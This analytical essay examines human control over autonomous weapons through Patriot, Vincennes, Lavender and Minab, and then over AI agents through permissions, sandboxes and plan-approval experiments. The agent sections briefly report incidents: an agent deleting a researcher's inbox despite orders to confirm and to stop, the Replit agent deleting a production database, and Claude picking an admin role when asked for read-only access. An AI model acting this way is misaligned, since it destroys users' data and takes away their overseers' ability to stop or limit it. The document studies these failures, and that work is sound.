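Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) uses an F-16 mission to show how much an air force decides before the pilot acts. Planners have already chosen the target, checked that it is lawful, estimated the harm to civilians, selected a bomb, and worked out the coordinates that go into the aircraft's computer. The pilot flies within range of the target and releases the bomb, which steers itself to the coordinates by satellite navigation. If there is cloud, the pilot may never see the target and has to rely on the planners' work.

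Ekelhof's account suggests that control of an attack is spread among many people, most of them on the ground. The pilot releases the bomb and so is formally in the loop, but is in no position to discover that the planners have picked the wrong building.

Armed forces also attack targets that appear unexpectedly, and there may be only minutes to identify them and estimate the harm. More of the judgement then falls to the pilot and whoever is on the radio.

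Ekelhof's F-16 example supports making decisions early much better than it supports making them general. The person who releases the weapon already depends on decisions that others made earlier. But the planners approved one particular target, which is a per-instance check even if it took place days before the flight. An autonomous weapon can remove that check. When a commander sends one to attack any tank in a valley, the planners approve a category, an area and a period, and no person ever selects the tank.

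### The dispute over meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The group wanted a standard that most governments could accept in principle before they agreed on what it meant. It got one, but diplomats then used the same words for different requirements.

The group Article 36 asks for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Richard Moyes set out its reasoning in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). A commander needs predictable technology, accurate information about where the weapon will operate, and a chance to act in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful. If a single "attack" could last for weeks and cover a whole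 region, the commander would be making that judgement about places and people nobody had looked at.

Article 36 opposes a single decision that covers too much, but the group does not demand approval for every shot. An attack in the legal sense can involve several strikes on several objects, so one decision could cover a group of vehicles in a small area.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the Dutch government's advisory bodies on international affairs and international law defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. They thought people could still have meaningful control over such a weapon through the "wider loop" of the targeting process, in which humans would choose the target criteria, assess the area, weigh the likely harm to civilians and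 decide whether to launch. Mark Roorda came to a similar conclusion in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), which goes through the alliance's six targeting phases and finds that humans make decisions about lawful use in the phases before launch.

Their argument is strong. Most of the judgements the law requires are easier to make at a desk with maps, lawyers and several hours than in a cockpit. Militaries have also long used weapons that nobody can recall after firing, such as artillery shells.

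Diplomats at the UN have discussed the extreme case as "boxed autonomy". Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports that the researcher Anja Dahlmann used the term for a weapon whose users take all their precautions beforehand. Once the weapon is operating, they cannot see the situation or immediately intervene. If the weapon detects a problem, it follows instructions that its makers or users gave it in advance. A shell is in flight for only a minute or so, but the situation around a drone that circles for hours may change greatly before it finishes.

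Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that if humans exercise control only during planning, nothing restrains the weapon after launch. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns on military robots. In their account, the human controller must prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. Planners can do some of this in advance, but they cannot respond to a school bus that drives into the target area after launch.

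Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for all weapons. They draw on a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which runs from a person who deliberates about each target to a machine that attacks with no human involvement. In between, software may list targets for a person to choose from, propose one target and wait for approval, or announce a target and allow a short time for a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter forms of control by default and let states agree on exceptions. A system that shoots down incoming shells to protect a ship might need only a veto, because there is no time for anything else and its targets are not people. An attack in a populated area would need much more human control.

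This is a sensible way to handle the differences between weapons, but a power to intervene after launch may be less useful than it seems. The operator needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and has to notice the bus in time. Experiments on automation give little reason to expect that of someone who has watched a reliable machine for hours.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because strict enough limits set in advance can partly replace later intervention. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the means of control into limits on the weapon, such as its targets, range and running time; limits on the setting, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements for people to supervise and intervene. A commander who cannot supervise a weapon can compensate by tightening the other limits. The Dutch position seems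 adequate for a weapon used against warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but not for one used over a city for a day, since nobody could know at launch what it would meet.

### What the UN expert group agreed

Governments have argued about these questions for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts called rolling texts. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiations based on his draft, though delegations still disagreed about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

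Hankyoreh 21 summarises Pakistan's explanation of that phrase, which is one of the clearer ones. Judgement means answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers, such as by starting or stopping an attack, changing its target, or setting its area and duration. A person may have one without the other. For example, an officer may know that a strike is unlawful but have no way to stop it. Another may have a stop button but see only a dot on a map, which gives very little basis for judging whether the strike is lawful.

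The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The chair maintained that the new wording meant much the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! questions this, because components can operate together even if nobody designed them as one system.

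The report's phrase for the human role is "control and human judgment". Portugal, Pakistan and others had wanted "human judgement and control". In the adopted phrase, "human" applies only to judgement, which leaves room to argue that a machine could supply the control. Türkiye's delegation read the phrase narrowly, saying that it created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

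Whatever the phrase means, the group removed much of the detail that would have given it practical content. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the draft of June 2026 and found that these clauses had disappeared:

| Clause in the June draft | What it would have added |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's operation to a sufficient degree | Testing before use, and records for a later review |
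| No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | A judgement about this weapon in this setting before launch |
| No substantial change to target or mission settings during operation unless a person makes or approves it | A guarantee that the weapon keeps to the category people approved |
| A legal review of modifications that affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets | A repeat of the review after important updates |
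| A limit on the number of attacks the weapon carries out by itself | A cap on the damage from one mistaken decision |

All five clauses would have strengthened control before launch. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review AI-selected targets. Tan adds that most of the cuts came on the last day, and that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations.

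Some of the objections were reasonable. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, and Türkiye said it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. But a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions from robotics, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

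States disagreed more sharply about the clause on anticipating effects. Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, and does not make foresight of the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States called the clause redundant because another provision already limited autonomous weapons to lawful uses. Austria found the objections hard to understand, since the clause had long been in the drafts without complaint. The clause asked only for as much foresight as existing law requires, which answers most of Israel's point. The redundancy objection is stronger, but a general duty to obey the law does not specifically require a commander to find out what a weapon will do in a particular town before launching it there.

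Before the September session, the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states to keep the draft's four specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. It also noted that the draft had already lost an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature.

The convention's review conference in Geneva made the next decision in November 2026. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions there require consensus, so any state can block them. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by the early hours of 21 November. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

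That wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks governments serious about one will now have to pursue it outside the convention. For now, a state that sends an autonomous weapon into a valley must obey the existing laws of war, but it decides for itself how large an area the weapon may cover and how long it may stay there.

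## Approving each target during an attack

Even with limits on targets, area and time, a person can also oversee the attack itself, either by approving each target before the weapon fires or by watching and calling off a mistake. How much this check helps depends on what the person can see and how long they have to look. Inquiries into attacks that killed the wrong people often record what the person could see and how long they had.

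### Two Patriot accidents in 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and soldiers watch the results in a cabin on a truck. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist, draws on more than 35 years of work on such systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

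During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to destroy ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. American units fired in 11 engagements, nine of which stopped Iraqi missiles. The other two hit friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a radio signal automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

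The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by features such as their flight path and lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The error was in how the category was defined, so it put any friendly aircraft on a similar path with broken IFF at risk.

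The crew could still have prevented the accident by waiting, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

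The US inquiry instead attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both explanations are correct, but they suggest different fixes. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado, while tighter criteria would also have protected other aircraft whose transponders failed.

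Such failures were predictable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were five million opportunities and the system erred once in a million. It would then display five false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so more than a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. A crew would be seriously mistaken to trust every symbol, even though the software was almost always right about aircraft.

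After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq. The officer directing the battalion's air battle ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The system was still in automatic mode, so the order made it fire. Interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

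The officer believed there was still a decision to make about whether to fire, but with the new check in place, the order itself caused the equipment to fire.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the crew saw, relying on unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the unit before the accident. The screen showed a missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The operators could have pressed a key to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

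The official findings add that two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile, and that each report made the others more confident. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) notes that the published summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a missile track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. According to US Central Command's summary, the operators instead mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. On either account, this was an instance error that three groups of people failed to catch. Three groups that rely on similar radars and software provide much less protection than three independent checks.

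Their failure also had earlier causes. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

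The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a better view of the sky, but a ballistic missile can easily arrive before they answer. The change in effect took Patriot out of the war, Hawley writes, but luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles for it to stop.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The software was wrong in both Patriot cases, but on the American cruiser USS Vincennes it was largely right and the crew misread it. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the jet, killing all 290 people on board.

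The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. The recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

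This was an instance error made by people. The rule, to defend the ship against attacking aircraft, was sound, and the information needed to apply it was on board. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The displays added to the problem, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and he relied on people who read the numbers from smaller screens and called them out.

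An approver can therefore add an error as well as miss one. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, but the captain of the Vincennes did not learn this before he fired. Asking the Sides for its captain's judgement would have been a better check than another warning from someone in the same room who had heard the same reports.

Crews still struggle with their displays. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of their identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Someone who doesn't know whether the receiver works can't conclude much from the lack of a friendly reply.

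### Lavender

Air-defence crews have minutes at most to approve a target, and Bode (2025) notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that they often have only a couple of seconds. Israeli officers who approved attacks on suspected militants in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, although no incoming missile forced them to decide quickly.

This figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, the list of suspected militants contained as many as 37,000 people.

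According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. It found that about 90% of the people named had links to Hamas, and it then approved Lavender for wide use. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly.

With 30 errors in a sample of 300 names, the usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%. The army had therefore checked the system upstream and knew roughly how often it was wrong. The worst failure came afterward, when commanders decided that the system was accurate enough to use for killing people.

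The estimate also applied only to the threshold in use when the army took the sample. The officers said the threshold changed, and that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose a high threshold selects 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and lowering it adds another 17,000, 30% of them wrongly. The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, with no change to the software. The officers also said that Lavender began to list police and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. These are category errors, and a commander could have prevented many of them by fixing the definition and the threshold and taking a new sample after any change.

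The later check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military ranks. This would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Screening the list by sex automatically would have been quicker, and the officer could have spent those hours on a few hundred doubtful cases.

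The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The reported failures rest on the testimony of six officers. Their account is specific and consistent with experiments on automation bias, but it is less authoritative than an official inquiry with access to the records would be.

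### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a military base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) cited further sources confirming that the inquiry pointed to the US military, and also reported a probable intelligence error.

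It is therefore reasonably clear that the error happened before the launch. The officers had a sound category, buildings on a military base, but they made an instance error by putting a building in it that no longer belonged there. A Tomahawk flies to the location its planners give it, so approval by the launch crew could hardly have helped unless someone also showed the crew a recent picture.

Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Anyone who had spent a few minutes looking at a current image of this target would probably have found the mistake.

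The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the armed forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign. 凤凰网 adds that some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but received no such warning. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The accounts differ on whether staff were warned, but they may concern different software or different people.

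The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) overstates AI's role. The Bloomberg investigation that Erfan relays lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon's full report might settle the matter, but advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff in October that it would not appear before 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

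If CNN's account is right, the platform lacked a mandatory check that it needed, such as a rule that nobody could release a target until someone had confirmed a recent image. Someone upstream would have to set that rule, even though it would require a check on each building.

| Case | Stage of the error | Human checks present | Why they failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Category: overly broad missile criteria | Crew's decision to fire | One minute, limited information, training to trust the system |
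| F/A-18, 2003 | Instance: a false missile report | Two batteries and a command centre; launchers on standby | Mutual reinforcement; the order to prepare triggered the launch |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Instance: crew misread correct data | Captain's decision to fire | Wrong verbal reports; no altitude on the main displays |
| Lavender, as reported | Category: loose definition and shifting threshold | Sample before wide use; approval of each person | Commanders accepted the error rate; approvers mainly checked sex |
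| Minab, 2026 | Instance: outdated record of one building | Target development at Central Command | Nobody verified the building's current use |

### Strikes that someone stopped

Every case in the table is a failure, because attacks that did not happen are rarely investigated. This makes approval look worse than it is. Bode's analysis of air-defence operators, for example, draws on the shooting down of three airliners and the two Patriot accidents. Such cases can help explain how human control fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

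There is also some evidence that human approval can prevent a mistaken attack. White was flying with another F/A-18, which survived even though the screen at a second Patriot battery, Alpha, began showing it as an enemy missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. They had more time because they were about 100 miles further back than Echo, the battery whose missiles hit White.

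The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once. The unit had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Before the invasion, Riggs had watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18.

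These episodes rest on one reporter and unnamed sources, and Riggs's account differs from the official one in places, such as which kind of missile the Tornado resembled on the screen. Even so, they change the estimate of how often Patriot crews caught errors. The crews failed to stop two. If Alpha's decision and Echo's were the only successes, the catch rate was two out of four, or 50%. If each of Echo's 15 tracks counts separately, it was 16 out of 18, or 89%. Riggs also reports hundreds of false tracks during the war. Counting those could raise the rate above 99%, though many of them may never have come close to causing a launch.

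The two accidents are compatible with any of these figures. To find the true one, an army would have to record every refusal and establish afterwards what the object was. Patriot units could not do this, since none of the data recorders in White's case worked, according to Riggs. The army would also have to count wrong refusals. If one of Echo's 15 tracks had been a real missile, the same distrust that may have saved friendly pilots would have led Echo to let it through.

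The cases also differ too much for one average to mean much. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. Patriot's operators had to judge a moving object in about a minute, and more time or one more reading might have saved the aircraft. The officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets could have taken longer, but that would have helped only if they had used the time to look at the evidence against each man.

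## Setting an AI agent's goal, plan and permissions in advance

Like a military planner, the person who puts an AI agent to work decides what the job is for, which cases it covers, how far the agent may go and when it must stop. Most current agents have controls for this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agents in everyday use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit the files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 let users write rules for its behaviour. Fifteen asked for approval of individual actions.

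### What a person decides before the agent starts

| Control | What the person decides | In the account example | What makes the agent comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | The goal, and sometimes the category | "Remove unused accounts" | The model's reading of the text |
| Instruction file | Standing rules for every job | "Never delete a customer who owes us money" | The model's reading of the text |
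| Plan approval | The steps and their order | Query, rehearse, export, delete | Mostly the model |
| Allow and deny rules | Which classes of action run, or fail, without a question | Allow queries, deny deletions | The harness |
| Sandbox | Which files, systems and networks the agent can reach | The test copy, but not the live database | The operating system or network |
| Spending limit | The most the agent may use | $50 of computing | The harness or the company that sends the bill |

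Instructions and plans are text that a model reads, so they work only as well as the model understands and follows them. Ordinary software enforces rules, sandboxes and limits, so they hold even when the model misunderstands the job.

Task instructions are usually short and leave a lot open. Wang and colleagues give the example of "fix this bug", which offers no basis for deciding whether a doubtful action is part of the job. "Remove unused accounts" has the same problem. An instruction can also give away more authority than its writer intended. For example, telling an agent to follow the instructions in a file gives authority to whoever wrote the file.

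An instruction file holds standing guidance that the harness shows to the model at the start of each session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the file is called CLAUDE.md. The rules can be as detailed as the user likes, but only the model enforces them. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

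Software can check some rules exactly. If a rule lets the agent read anything inside one project folder, a program can compare each request with the folder's name and always get the right answer. A model that has to judge whether reading the computer's password file is "relevant" to repairing a website can only estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that exact rules are more reliable. This is true of enforcement, but an exact rule can still describe the wrong category, as the 24-month rule does.

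A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent works. Whoever sets it up decides in advance about a whole category of actions, those that would cross its boundary. Products differ greatly in where they put this boundary. Wang and colleagues note that the coding agent Aider has no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex works in a container without network access.

In the account example, the execution error occurred when the agent typed the live database's address during what should have been a rehearsal. A sandbox that let the agent reach only the test copy at that stage would have made the command fail. But a sandbox has to be restrictive enough to prevent such errors. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to an overly broad sandbox that gave the agent write access to live resources during development work.

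People also become less cautious once they trust the boundary. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention there. This is sensible for a rehearsal but less sensible for the deletion itself, because the agent must then be able to reach the live database, and the sandbox can no longer block wrong actions while allowing right ones.

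A spending limit caps a total regardless of the individual cases. The total is usually money or tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, but a company could also cap deletions. With a cap of 500 accounts a day, the agent would wrongly delete about 38 of the 3,000 automated customers on the first day, and some of them would probably complain before the second day. The clause limiting the number of attacks, which negotiators cut from the UN's draft on autonomous weapons, would have worked the same way.

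Developers seem to want such limits mainly after they have needed one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

### Approving and editing the plan

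Many agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. The user can accept the plan, reject it or ask for revisions. *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype from Microsoft, displays the plan as a list of steps that the user can edit, then shows progress through the list as the agent completes each step.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) gives several reasons for users and agents to plan together, including that users know things about the task that the agent does not, that they may be better planners in some fields, and that they can watch the work less closely once they have seen the plan. The last reason is a hypothesis, and relying on it is risky because an agent can carry out a good plan badly.

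Developers seem to care about this stage. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, and planning ranked lowest. Only 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes depends on what the plan contains. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved in public software projects. These plans most often contained the steps, the files and locations involved, and the tests that would confirm the work. A plan to delete 40,000 accounts could cover all of this in detail but mention the 24-month rule only briefly, or only inside a query that the reviewer never opens. To check the category, a reviewer will often have to ask for the rule, the number of matches and a few examples.

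Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but the 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors. A user may reject a workable plan because they prefer another programming library, want a smaller change or have remembered something they forgot to ask for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers said they stepped in when an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and whether an approach is overcomplicated is often a matter of taste.

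Suppose that 10 plans in 100 contain a real error and that users reject 39 of the 100. The rejected plans could include all 10 faulty ones and 29 sound ones, for a catch rate of 100%, or they could all be sound, for a catch rate of 0%. If users rejected plans at random, they would stop 39% of both the faulty and the sound plans on average.

The gap between 39% and 3% also doesn't prove that people look harder at plans, because a plan bundles many decisions and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole plan. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, they would reject about 39% of plans that contain 16 decisions each (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

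Rejections of this kind are still useful, because changing the approach before the agent starts avoids having to undo its work later, whether or not the original plan was wrong. But to measure how many faulty plans its reviewers stop, a company has to know which plans were faulty.

### An experiment with both placements

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) compared checks on an assistant's plan with checks on its actions, using tasks with known right answers. They had 248 people supervise an assistant built on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as it carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. There were four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, another could check each action, a third could do both and the fourth could do neither.

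People who edited the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Splitting mattered because the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. People who checked the execution saw each proposed action before it ran. They could let it proceed, suggest a correction or replace it with their own action. If they disliked the result, they could ask for another try.

The table shows the share of people in each group whose task ended correctly.

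| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency trades | Faulty | .00 | .10 | .00 | .13 |
| 2. Credit card repayment | Faulty | .78 | .66 | .72 | .75 |
| 3. Television repair | Faulty | .44 | .36 | .42 | .52 |
| 4. Alarms | Correct | .95 | .75 | .89 | .82 |
| 5. Flights | Correct | .98 | .92 | .91 | .90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Correct | .06 | .03 | .23 | .22 |
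| Average | | .54 | .47 | .53 | .56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot rank the placements overall. The individual tasks are more informative.

In task 1, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both trades under one main step, so the assistant made the first trade and never attempted the second. People who checked only the execution all failed. They saw a correct purchase, which they had good reason to approve, but no request for the missing sale, and by then they could not add a step to the plan. People who could edit the plan could split the step in two. Only about one in nine of them finished the task correctly, but that was still a statistically reliable improvement.

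In Task 6, the plan was correct but the execution went wrong. The user wanted a trip to Japan with particular dates, sights and hotel prices. When the assistant had to choose among suggested itineraries, it usually chose one that did not match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, because the assistant had not yet made the choice. Checking the execution raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, but most people still did not compare the itinerary with the request carefully enough to correct it.

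Tasks 4, 5 and 6 all began with correct plans, which people made worse by editing them. The researchers rated all three plans 5 out of 5 before editing, and the average ratings afterward were between 4.3 and 4.8. The damage was greatest in task 4, where the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. Without human involvement, 95% of runs succeeded, compared with 75% when people edited the plan and nobody checked the execution.

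Across all tasks, the 121 people who could edit plans deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times. Some deletions probably removed details that looked redundant to a person but the assistant needed. People who took part in planning were less confident in the plan and found the work more demanding.

The experiment also provides evidence against watching less closely after approving a good plan. In 717 cases the assistant started from a top-rated plan, and in 235 of them the result was still wrong. About half of those failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as an amount or a date. Anthropic describes a similar, more recent case at the company. Someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, which would have looked fine as a line in a plan, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

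GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current agent would rarely fail at any of these tasks. The rule that each step becomes one action was also specific to this assistant. We can therefore infer almost nothing about today's agents from the success rates. The participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result.

However, the explanations for tasks 1 and 6 do not depend on the model. An action the agent omits never generates an approval request, and a plan cannot show a choice the agent has not yet made. The harm from editing may matter even more with better agents, because their plans have fewer faults to fix. Suppose people fix 20% of faulty plans and spoil 5% of sound ones. If half of 100 plans are faulty, they fix 10 and spoil two or three. If only five are faulty, they fix one and spoil about five. A current agent might reduce this harm by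 objecting to bad edits, but these experiments did not test that.

### How many faulty plans people catch

He and his colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The plan in task 1 could not succeed as written, but only about one in six of the people who could not edit it said they did not trust it. The fault is hard to see without knowing that the assistant would carry out just one action per step, and some participants may not have known this. Participants described the plans as organised and clear, and the researchers suspect that these qualities made the faulty plans convincing.

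A more recent experiment used longer documents and a better model. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans each contained a different planted error: an illogical step, a missing essential step, or irrelevant steps. The reviewers had to say what, if anything, was wrong, and they were right less often about the faulty plans than about the sound ones.

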